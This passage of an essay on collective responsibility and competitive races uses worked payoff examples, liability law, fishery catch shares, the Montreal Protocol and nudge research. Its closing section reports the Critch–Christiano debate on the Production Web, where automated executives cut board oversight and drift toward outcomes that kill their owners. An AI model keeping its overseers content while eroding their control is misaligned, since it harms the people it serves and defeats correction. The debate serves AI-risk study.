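When rivals are undecided, the expected harm from one firm's speeding is well above its equal share, which is 100. When they are almost certain to speed, it is close to zero. A manager who gives other people's losses a weight of only 0.1 would hold back in the second row, because a tenth of the combined losses (172 plus the 9 that her rivals lose) is about 18. In the third row the same calculation gives 1.6, which is less than the 2 she gains, so she speeds. This leaves out her own firm's losses from the catastrophe. Modest goodwill can therefore be enough to restrain a firm early in a race, but not once every firm expects its rivals to speed.

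Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks an act can help to change an outcome without itself making the difference. In her example, adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more. Nefsky argues that people have a reason to give their pints as long as the outcome still depends on what people do from now on. This reason would disappear if a machine were certain to fill the rest of the cart anyway. She treats George's dilemma as a separate problem because the harm in that case will happen whatever he does.

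Nefsky also doubts that symbolic participation can replace real help. If adding water mattered only because it expressed solidarity, people could keep their water and hold up a banner instead. A firm could likewise publish a statement of concern about safety and go on speeding. But a manager can't use Nefsky's distinction to tell whether the outcome in her industry is still open. That depends on how many rivals might stop and what would persuade them, so she still needs the probabilities in the table.

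In his 1988 draft, Parfit adds that if refusing can't make things worse, people should refuse whenever there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If refusing has a downside, they need to know more about what the others will do. A firm that stops speeding alone loses 2 but spares its rivals 9, so from an impartial point of view it should stop even if the catastrophe is certain. This changes if another firm takes over its customers and speeds in its place, since the rivals are then no better off.

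### When refusal works

Refusal has more effect when skills are scarce. If a project needs 20 specialists and only 25 people in the world are qualified, six refusals will leave it short, but if 1,000 people are qualified, it takes 981 refusals. A person who is easy to replace today may have been hard to replace ten years ago, when few people had the training.

Having few competitors also helps. In the table above, a firm whose nine rivals are each 90 percent likely to speed has less than a 1 percent chance of determining whether a catastrophe happens. If there were only three firms and two speeding were enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance would be 18 percent.

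A worker who refuses to help launch a dangerous product can delay it, even if the employer is certain to find a replacement. Suppose the product has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month it is on the market, until researchers produce a fix two years from now. The total risk is 21 percent if it goes on sale immediately, but 17 percent if the refusal delays the launch by six months. The delay does not reduce this risk if researchers can find the fix only by watching the product in use.

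Finally, one refusal can encourage others. Glover used "spirals" for cases in which a small act has growing effects, as when a political party loses votes because people have seen it losing votes. If each refusal prompted 0.8 more on average, one would lead to a total of about five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), as many as the ten firms need. If each prompted 0.5, the total would be only two. A refusal has to be known to encourage others, so someone who resigns quietly loses much of this possible effect.

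Employees who refuse to work on a project can make their company withdraw without ending the project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google needed its engineers and decided not to renew the contract. But the Pentagon could choose among many companies, and it continued the programme with other contractors.

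### Whether pressure excuses taking part

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson thought an official is responsible if something they did or failed to do was a cause of the outcome, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He didn't want to blame only the person at the top, or to blame everyone equally.

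Competing firms often say they have no choice, and this excuse is strongest if a careful firm would go bankrupt. But even bankruptcy is quite unlike the threat of death in Alexander's country of electric shocks. When a company closes, its staff may have to look for work and its shareholders may lose money, but that hardly justifies putting thousands of strangers at risk. An employee with a sick child and no savings may have a better excuse than the firm that employs her.

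If pressure did excuse every firm, nobody would be responsible for a catastrophe that ten firms had caused. *Responsibility Voids* (2011), by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, examines committee decisions that leave no member responsible for the outcome. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible only if that person contributed to the outcome, in the sense of the NESS test, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. All ten speeding firms meet the first condition. They also meet the second if they could reasonably have held back, because a firm that holds back contributes nothing to the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe still happens.

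The basic ten-firm example therefore has no responsibility void. A void appears only if holding back was too much to ask of every firm, or if no firm could have known about the danger. A firm that made a comfortable profit and had read the warnings has neither excuse, although its refusal alone would not have saved anyone.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame works for wrongs with an identifiable culprit but works badly for harms that arise when millions of people follow accepted rules. One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or employer has treated her illegally. Young argued that everyone who takes part in the processes behind such a harm shares a responsibility to change them, which people can only fulfil by acting together. In her view, how much each person should do depends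 on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organize with others.

For the ten firms, this means that even a careful firm should help change how the industry works, and that a firm that had no choice about speeding this year could still have supported a rule against it. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young was too reluctant to assign blame for the past. If someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing for ten years, it is hard to see why nobody should blame them. The objection is convincing because people can easily postpone a duty if they are never blamed for neglecting it.

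### Accidents, structures and negligence

In a 2023 post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to sorting catastrophes into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. The post started an argument about whether people who write about AI risk hide negligence behind neutral words. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. He expects developers to release AI systems recklessly unless regulation stops them, and considers most of the risk structural, like that of climate change.

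Several readers denied that "accident" excuses anyone. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA. He also noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Another reader replied that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger saw merit in Rohin Shah's view that "structural" excuses people more easily than "accident" does. But he worried that if people talked only about accidents, they would just ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

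Krueger and Shah can both be right, because a risk can be both structural and negligent. A manager who understands the danger and rushes ahead for extra profit is both responding to an incentive and being reckless. An investigator who labels a risk structural or negligent still has to find out what the manager knew and what she would have lost by holding back.

One reader suggested using "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger answered that researchers would check whether they felt reckless, find that they didn't, and conclude that the risk was low. This is a good reason not to rely on conscience alone. Courts avoid the problem by asking how a reasonable person would have behaved, so a defendant can be negligent without having felt careless.

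### Making firms pay

Liability gives selfish managers a reason to hold back. If courts made every speeding firm compensate its nine rivals in full, speeding would cost it another 9. If the probability of having to pay is *p*, the expected cost is 9*p*, and the firm holds back when *p* is above about 0.22. A 22 percent chance of paying full compensation therefore has the same effect on a manager's decision as giving her rivals' losses a weight of 22 percent.

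That can be hard to achieve, because a claimant usually has to prove several things. Suppose the rivals must prove that they suffered a loss, then trace it to a particular firm, then show that the firm was at fault, with a 60 percent chance of success at each step. The firm pays in only 21.6 percent of cases. Its expected cost is 1.94, so speeding is still slightly profitable.

Courts need a provable harm because compensation is supposed to equal the loss, and the losses from a general decline in public trust are hard to document. A firm that takes a 1 percent risk of disaster will also usually avoid a lawsuit, because there is usually no disaster to sue over. Liability can still deter such a firm if it expects to pay for all the damage when a disaster does happen.

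The claimant must also trace the harm to a defendant, or courts would make people pay for harm that others did. This requirement can also protect a group of guilty firms. A court that applied the but-for test strictly would hold none of the ten speeding firms liable, because no single firm made the difference. Judges have sometimes relaxed the test. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue several makers of a drug that had harmed her before birth, although she couldn't identify which company had made her mother's pills. Each company's liability depended on its share of the market.

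A similar rule would change the ten firms' calculations. Suppose the catastrophe does 1,000 in damage to outsiders and the speeding firms must split the cost equally. When all ten speed, each pays 100. A firm that stops gives up 2 and saves 100, even though the other nine still cause the catastrophe. Every firm then has a reason to stop without waiting for the others. Under the but-for test, by contrast, each firm is safer from a lawsuit when more firms speed.

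Firms might still argue that they only did what everyone else in the industry was doing. An American appeals court rejected this defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

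Even a perfect court can't collect more than a defendant owns. A firm worth 50 can lose at most 50, whether it does 100 or 100,000 in damage, so liability deters it least from causing the largest disasters. Liability can't deter a firm from risking a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

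## Interventions that change the rules of competition

Courts act after a disaster, but a government can make speeding unprofitable beforehand. In the ten-firm example, where speeding leaves a firm 2 better off, a charge of 2.5 for speeding would leave it 0.5 worse off. All ten firms would then hold back, even if their managers cared only about profit, so none would pay the charge.

People who blame a catastrophe on competition usually recommend keeping the same competitors but changing what each choice earns them. They might also recommend limiting how many firms can compete, making it easier to see who is holding back, or getting competitors to sign a binding agreement.

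### How high a charge has to be

A charge just above 2 is enough to deter firms that calculate, but not enough in a market where unprofitable firms go bankrupt and the rest copy the leader. Suppose the charge is 2.5 and one manager speeds anyway, out of vanity. Her firm gains 3, loses 1 through the damage to public trust, and pays the charge, so it ends up losing 0.5. Her nine careful rivals lose 1 each from the same damage. Her firm would have done better by holding back, but it is still ahead of the others, so it is the last to go bankrupt and the first that others imitate. Only a charge above 3 puts a speeding firm behind the careful ones.

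The charge also has to be higher if inspectors miss some of the firms that speed. If they catch one in four, a charge of 2.5 costs a speeding firm only about 0.6 on average, and the charge would have to exceed 8 to deter a firm that weighs the average cost against the gain from speeding.

Limiting entry reduces the damage even if every firm speeds. When *n* firms all speed, each gains 3 and loses *n*, so ten firms lose 7 each, five lose 2 each, and two gain 1 each. Five firms also can't cause a catastrophe that requires six firms to speed. But licences protect the firms that hold them from competition, so prices may rise, and five firms that each double in size may do as much damage as ten.

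Making restraint visible helps firms police each other, because the threat of retaliation works better when they notice cheating quickly. If they notice it after a year, the threat deters any firm that values each year's profit at more than 22 percent of the previous year's. That threshold rises to 74 percent if cheating stays hidden for five years, and to 86 percent if it stays hidden for ten. Inspections can therefore prevent a catastrophe without any charge, as long as the firms are reasonably patient.

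### Holding back if enough others do

A firm that is willing to hold back, but not to go first, can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back that takes effect only if enough rivals make the same promise. Until they do, the firm can keep competing as before, so signing alone does not put it at a disadvantage.

The outcome depends heavily on how many signatures the agreement requires. The table shows what each firm gets if exactly that many firms sign and the rest speed. Without an agreement, all ten speed and get −7. The last column assumes that each firm independently has a 95 percent chance of signing.

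| Signatures required | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Chance that enough firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −2 | Almost 100% |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 0 | No outsiders | 60% |

If all ten firms have to sign, no firm gains by staying out, because its refusal would bring back the loss of 7. But one stubborn manager can block the agreement or demand payment for joining it. If only eight have to sign, the agreement can still take effect if two managers refuse, but every firm would like to be one of the two that stay out.

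The condition doesn't prevent cheating once the agreement is in force. A signatory that secretly speeds still gains 2, just as the fish farmer in Alexander's story gained by disconnecting his filter. So the agreement also needs inspections, along with a penalty for cheating or a clause that releases the other signatories if one cheats.

### Ending the race to fish

Fisheries provide some of the best evidence that changing the rules can change the outcome, because governments have often changed the rules while most of the fishers stayed the same. Many governments limit the total catch of a species and close the season when the fleet reaches the limit. No crew owns a share of that total, so each tries to catch as much as it can before the others do. They buy bigger boats than they need and go out in dangerous weather. By the early 1990s, the halibut season in much of Alaska had shrunk to a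 few openings of about 24 hours each.

Under catch shares, the government gives each fisher, cooperative or community a fixed percentage of the total allowed catch, and holders can usually sell their shares. A fisher with a 2 percent share can catch it in March or in October, so fishing faster than others no longer brings a larger catch. Alaska introduced shares for halibut in 1995, and the season that year lasted about eight months.

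Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested whether this was typical. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared the two before and after the change. On average, catch shares made seasons longer. In Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017), Smith calls this the first broad, systematic evidence that catch shares slow the race. Some fisheries where crews caught several species were exceptions, because some crews hurried to catch the less valuable fish so they could take more care over the rest.

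This test is almost the reverse of the studies of leaders who died in office, in which the person changed and the situation stayed the same. If the seasons had been short because halibut crews were unusually reckless, a new way of dividing the catch should not have lengthened them. Some fishers sell their shares and leave, so changes over many years may partly reflect who remains, but this is less likely to explain a change in the first year.

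However, a longer season does not guarantee more fish. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable catch shares by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch. About 27 percent of the world's fisheries met this definition in 2003, but the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares.

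That comparison would be misleading if governments tended to give catch shares to fisheries that were already healthy. Costello and colleagues therefore compared fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species, and still found a gap of about 7 percentage points. Other differences between the fisheries could explain part of this gap, so the trend is better evidence. In fisheries without catch shares, the proportion that had collapsed rose by 0.54 points a year. Each year under catch shares reduced the chance of collapse by about half a point, which roughly cancelled the rise. Costello and colleagues estimate that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9 percent would have been collapsed in 2003.

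### Which fisheries adopt catch shares, and who loses

The 9 percent estimate extrapolates from about one fishery in a hundred to all the others. Most of the early adopters were in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where governments can afford to count what boats bring ashore. A government that can't enforce an ordinary catch limit probably can't enforce individual shares of one either.

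The effect of the shares is also hard to separate from the effect of the catch limit. A catch share is a percentage of a total catch that scientists help set, and many of the fisheries in the comparison probably had no effective limit. The ecologist Timothy Essington studied North American fisheries in 2010 and found that catch shares mainly made conditions steadier from year to year, with little change in the average size of fish populations. Where a government already enforces a sensible limit, catch shares may benefit fishers more than they help fish populations.

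Owning a share gives a fisher only a weak reason to protect the stock. Suppose a fisher with a 2 percent share illegally lands an extra $1,000 worth of fish, which reduces everyone's future catches by a total of $3,000. His part of the loss is $60, so he still gains by cheating. Shares remove the reward for catching fish quickly, but somebody still has to inspect the boats for illegal catches.

A government can end the race in several ways, and its choice largely determines who benefits. People who receive no shares often lose out. Governments usually allocate shares according to past catches, so boat owners get a valuable asset while deckhands get nothing and newcomers have to buy their way in. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee decided that Iceland's system had discriminated against two fishermen in this way. Sea Grant, an American research programme for coasts and fisheries, reports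 critics' complaint that shares end up with corporations at the expense of small-scale fishers. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) describes two remedies that have worked in some places: limits on how much of a fishery one owner can hold, and quotas that belong to whole communities.

### The Montreal Protocol

One government usually manages the fisheries near a coast, but no government is in charge of the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. An OECD paper explains that CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape. A country that gives them up therefore bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, as a firm does when it holds back.

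Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It was a conditional commitment that took effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. The first version required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only half. Jehn (2026) attributes much of the later success to strict monitoring and to regular meetings at which members could revise the targets. In 1990 they agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000.

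The protocol also changed what a country could gain by staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this was meant to stop producers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such restrictions can make every country want to join a treaty they would all otherwise want to stay out of, provided enough others have joined.

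Suppose that, among the ten firms, those that join an agreement hold back and refuse to do business with firms that speed, and that each refusal lowers a speeding firm's payoff by 0.5. With three members, an outsider gains 2 by speeding and loses 1.5, so it stays out. With five members, it loses 2.5, so it joins, which increases the loss for any firm still speeding. An agreement that starts with five members will therefore grow to ten, while one that starts with three will fall apart. Requiring a minimum number of signatures before the agreement takes effect can ensure that it starts above the tipping point.

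A report summarized by Routledge (1996) concluded that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had contributed significantly to attracting signatories. Developing countries had another reason to join after 1990, when the members created a fund to help them pay to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had more time to comply, but according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, their commitments were just as binding as those of richer countries.

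Incentives alone don't explain the agreement to limit CFCs, because identifiable people and companies had to create those incentives. Diplomats credited a new environmental awareness, and companies said they had just followed the science. Maxwell (1997) thinks these accounts are too simple and adds the part played by DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, and other large chemical companies. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so a company that switched alone would have lost customers to its rivals. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986.

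DuPont's decision to support the Montreal Protocol probably mattered a great deal, because no small producer could have replaced it as a supporter if it had fought the treaty. Its managers may not have been unusually public-spirited, since any managers in their position might have seen the same opportunity. It is harder to judge how replaceable the diplomats were. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, pushed hard for an agreement, but there is no way to test whether the negotiations would have succeeded without him.

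Monitoring remained important long after the treaty succeeded. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. Instruments in other countries could detect undeclared violations because the chemical spreads through the air.

### Whether advice to individuals gets in the way

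Trade restrictions and catch shares are hard to introduce, so governments often try to influence individual choices instead. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about twenty years designing policies to do this before deciding that they had focused on the wrong level. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they contrast the "i-frame", which treats social problems as problems of individual behaviour, with the "s-frame", which looks at rules and institutions.

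They first object that individual measures achieve little. They cite a review of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", government teams that try to improve people's choices without forbidding any. The nudges changed the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

Their more serious complaint is that individual measures weaken support for systemic ones, and that companies take advantage of this. In an excerpt from their 2026 book, *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, they describe an advertisement in which an actor dressed as a Native American paddles a canoe through floating rubbish. It encouraged viewers to blame litterers for pollution, and companies that sold throwaway packaging helped pay for the campaign.

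A company may blame consumers when legislators propose a tax, but blame the market when investigators ask about its own conduct. Both explanations make someone else responsible for changing.

In six experiments in 2019, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested whether offering a nudge reduces public support for other policies. The economist Richard Thaler had pointed out the lack of evidence for this effect, according to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, their account of how the research began. In one experiment, about 200 people imagined deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70 percent supported it. When they could also choose a nudge that signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out, support for the tax fell to 55 percent, even though they could choose both.

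In another experiment, the green nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, while a nudge about retirement savings didn't affect it. So people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Among graduates who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first.

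The choice may have been sensible given what people believed. In the first experiment, they thought the nudge would work about as well as the tax and cause much less pain. If that had been true, the tax would have been unnecessary. In the last experiment, 72 percent supported the tax when the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, compared with 60 percent of those who heard about the nudge without this information. The crowding-out therefore seems to come largely from overestimating the nudge's effect, a mistake that an honest description can correct.

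Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, replied to Chater and Loewenstein that surveys like these are no evidence of how governments make decisions. He had worked on more than 2,000 regulations and could not remember an individual measure stopping a systemic one. He thought it more plausible that individual measures draw attention to a problem and build support for stronger action. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior officials had told them of cases where nudges had weakened support for reform. They also said that crowding-out was not one of the main reasons for slow progress on climate change.

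Later evidence is mixed. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic approaches compete for limited attention. But researchers who tested this in Australia and Iran reported in 2025 that showing people individual climate solutions did not reduce their support for systemic ones. There is fairly good evidence that a nudge can reduce support for a tax in a survey, but very little evidence that a nudge has ever prevented a tax from being adopted.

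Chater and Loewenstein also suggest that people treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, so that the more they blame individuals, the less they blame the system. They cite Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, but it gives little support to this way of thinking, because its degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total.

### Measures that work at both levels

Chater and Loewenstein define a systemic measure as one that changes the rules of a game, and an individual measure as one that changes how people play it. They accept that which category a measure falls into depends on the game being considered. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops only nudges smokers, who can still buy them, but it is a binding rule for shopkeepers.

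Liability law also works at both the individual and the systemic level. A verdict holds one firm responsible for what it did, and the prospect of such verdicts reduces what every firm can expect to earn by rushing. Similarly, when a licensing authority removes one dangerous firm, it warns the rest.

Rules and goodwill can also work together. A charge of 1 halves the net gain from speeding, which lowers the weight a manager has to give her rivals' losses from about 22 percent to about 11. A government that can't get a charge of 2.5 through its legislature might still succeed with a smaller one, if enough managers care a little about the harm they do.

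A small charge can also reduce goodwill. In an experiment published by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Suppose a charge of 1 has the same effect on a manager who previously held back, and lowers the weight she gives her rivals' losses from 25 to 10 percent. The charge and the 0.9 she now counts for her rivals' losses add up to less than the 2 she earns by speeding, so she speeds. A charge above 2 would deter her even if she gave her rivals' losses no weight.

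### Who makes the rules

Somebody has to campaign for a charge before the ten firms can benefit from it. If the campaign costs 10 and the charge would spare each firm a loss of 7, the firms would save 70 in total, but none would pay for the campaign alone. Each firm would rather let the others campaign, just as it would rather let them hold back. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this problem is less severe for a large member of a group, because it may gain enough to pay for the benefit by itself. DuPont's size may help explain its support for a CFC treaty.

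The same advantage lets large companies write rules that mainly protect themselves. Two commentators on Chater and Loewenstein's work warned that "poor nudging can waste resources; poor regulation can lay waste to us all." In reply, Chater and Loewenstein agree that caution is necessary, but they think the worst regulations are usually those drafted by powerful opponents of change. Thaler objected that they were too confident that governments would share their values. His objection is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks a systemic explanation leads straight to a remedy, because legislators and inspectors also have careers and budgets to protect.

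Governments also compete with each other, as they do in the Production Web. If a country enforces fishing limits strictly, boats may register elsewhere, and some countries earn money by registering foreign ships with few checks. This is one reason catch shares work best in national waters. The Montreal Protocol partly solved the problem by making it costly for countries to shelter producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but that required most countries with large markets to act together.

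Some groups enforce their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to put their nets. They began drawing lots for the places and then moving one place along each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. If anyone took the wrong place, the fisher whose turn it was would be there to object. The system needed very little outside enforcement, but there were only about a hundred fishers and they could easily see each other's boats. Rival states with secret laboratories can't rely on seeing what the others are doing.

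### A power strong enough to end competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a much more drastic solution, which he calls a "singleton". *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unrestrained competition might eventually eliminate much of what people value, and that perhaps only a singleton could prevent this.

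*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it, unless that civilization controls its members much better than ours does. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, one malicious person in a million would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and prevention would require extraordinarily effective policing. Bostrom also imagines a technology that gives many actors a reason to do a little damage each, which adds up to a catastrophe. This second case is much closer to the ten-firm example, and he thinks it would call for effective global governance.

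To show what the policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for signs of a forbidden activity. He doesn't claim governments should build such a system now. He acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power forever, and that a world government might make terrible mistakes with no rival left to correct them.

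Whether a single world power is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how dangerous competition is and how long it would last. Suppose competition carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and a single world power would remove this risk but have a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, competition is slightly safer over twenty years, when its total risk is 18 percent, but far more dangerous over a century, when its total risk is 63 percent. A treaty that cut the yearly risk to 0.2 percent would lower the risk over a century to 18 percent without creating a single world power. The case for creating one is therefore weak unless less drastic measures have failed or clearly will.

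A singleton would also make the character of a few people far more important. Jones and Olken's results suggest that leaders matter most where institutions are weak. A singleton's rulers could face even fewer restraints than ordinary autocrats do, because no other state could oppose them and their subjects would have nowhere to flee.

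## The dispute over the Production Web: would well-aligned AI systems stop a harmful process?

A singleton would stop a harmful competitive process by ending competition. A less drastic hope is that companies and states could keep competing safely if each had aligned AI systems, meaning systems that reliably try to do what it wants. Critch's Production Web story describes companies that automate until humans lose control. Every board has software that seems to serve it well, yet everyone dies. Critch published the story on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and other AI safety researchers replied in the comments that it could happen only if the software was badly misaligned.

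Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about which intervention works, and therefore about what researchers should do. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how AI-equipped companies and countries might bargain. Christiano thought the Production Web was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

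### Ten loyal machines

Suppose each of the ten firms replaces its manager with an AI system that cares only about the firm's owners. If we leave out the catastrophe, all ten systems speed, just as the managers did, and each firm ends up 7 worse off, even though no system has deceived or disobeyed anyone. Critch worried that AI systems could each serve their owners in this way and still produce a result that is bad for all the owners.

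However, a capable system would notice that every firm would be better off if all ten held back, and a loyal one would tell its owners. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people with loyal AI systems could have those systems work out how to cooperate. Another reader wondered why automated chief executives wouldn't each propose a deal to their boards and then approach the other companies. Critch expected such bargaining to fail or never start, and mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

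Owners have a strong reason to overcome that obstacle if they would otherwise die. If speeding harmed only outsiders, they would have no reason to, because each firm would gain 3 and lose nothing. Ten perfectly loyal systems would then speed with their owners' full approval. The Production Web is an awkward example of Critch's point because it kills the owners too.

### A chief executive who stops asking

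Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions that an aligned chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people. Critch answered that the automated executive would at first meet the board regularly for guidance. The board would find that the meetings slowed the company and tell the executive to hold fewer. The executive might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would wish that the other boards would stop cutting back on meetings.

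Christiano thought that an executive like this was a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while making decisions that will eventually kill its members. He asked why it would not openly explain the danger to the board members, and why it would not work as hard to secure food and oxygen when they ran short as it had to secure electricity for its factories.

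Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, so he could call the executive highly aligned and still say that it drifted. Christiano also accepted degrees of alignment, but put this executive near the bottom of the scale. Critch also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned". A system with an independent 99.99 percent chance of serving its owners in each decision has only a 37 percent chance of serving them in all of 10,000 decisions. But occasional lapses are much less dangerous if the board can find and correct them.

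Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. A system that a small team could correct in a couple of days would be only slightly misaligned. If correcting it took a large part of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description would fit better.

The strength of the competitive pressure also depends on how much the meetings slow a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one without meetings grows by 20 percent a year. If the one with meetings grows by 18 percent, it will still be 71 percent as large as its rival after twenty years. If it grows by 10 percent, it will be only 18 percent as large. Critch's story works only in something like the second case, unless investors abandon companies that lag only slightly. A later reviewer of the essay thought Critch had assumed too readily that businesses always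 make the most efficient change, since large ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object.

### How much human values cost a competitor

Christiano's main economic argument was that a competitor loses very little by preserving human values. A company that pursues only growth can reinvest everything it earns, while one that serves people must spend some of its income keeping them safe and comfortable. He thought this spending would be a tiny share of income in a very rich economy. He wrote that if the average savings rate were 99 percent and his own were 95 percent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

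The size of the fall depends on the model. Suppose all income comes from wealth, everyone earns the same return, and saved income compounds continuously. Each owner's wealth then grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate. If the economy grows by a factor of *G* and the average savings rate is *S*, a small owner with savings rate *s* keeps *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1) of the original share. With Christiano's numbers, this is 10,000^(−0.04), or about 0.69, so the owner would lose less than a third of that share.

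The result can be much worse if the percentages apply to wealth instead of income. Suppose most owners consume 1 percent of their wealth each year and Christiano consumes 5 percent of his. His share then shrinks by about 4 percent a year however fast the economy grows, so the loss has more time to accumulate when growth is slow.

| Yearly growth of the economy | Years until it has grown 10,000-fold | Part of the original share that remains |
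|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 58% |
| 30% | 35 | 24% |
| 3% | 312 | 0.0003% |

Christiano did not specify a model. "Savings rate" normally refers to income, so 0.69 is the more natural answer, and it supports his argument better than his own estimate did. But it assumes that people are willing to save almost everything. An owner who saved only 50 percent of income would keep about 1 percent of the original share, but would still become about 105 times richer through growth.

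Whether such an owner is safe depends on prices. If the price of farmland rises 10,000-fold along with the economy, someone who is 105 times richer can buy only about 1 percent as much of it as before. The people in Critch's story die when farmland, water and oxygen run out, so their share of the world's wealth could matter more than how much wealth they have. They could protect themselves by owning the land directly, as long as the law still protected property.

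Christiano added that taxes already move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences would, and that war can redistribute it even faster. He therefore thought any serious danger would come from war or insecure property, and that people worried about it should discuss which treaties would prevent it. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he expected the main difficulty to be getting rivals to agree to preserve human values. The savings calculation omits this difficulty because it assumes that courts protect owners and that AI managers hand over profits when asked.

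### A subculture that favours efficiency

Critch illustrated how rivals could fail to agree by imagining two cultures with very powerful AI, both of which want to preserve human values. In one culture, a subculture that cares more about efficient business grows. Its automated companies make the whole culture more productive, until the other culture feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. Each change is too small to prompt the leaders to negotiate. The AI systems do what their users want throughout, but power passes to users who care less and less about human survival.

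Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would win, since people who care about human welfare can also use the best technology and invest nearly everything they own. Critch replied that people who want influence often find it easiest to invest in efficiency-minded organizations or copy them. He also borrowed a suggestion from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values may beat groups with mixed values because they can coordinate more easily.

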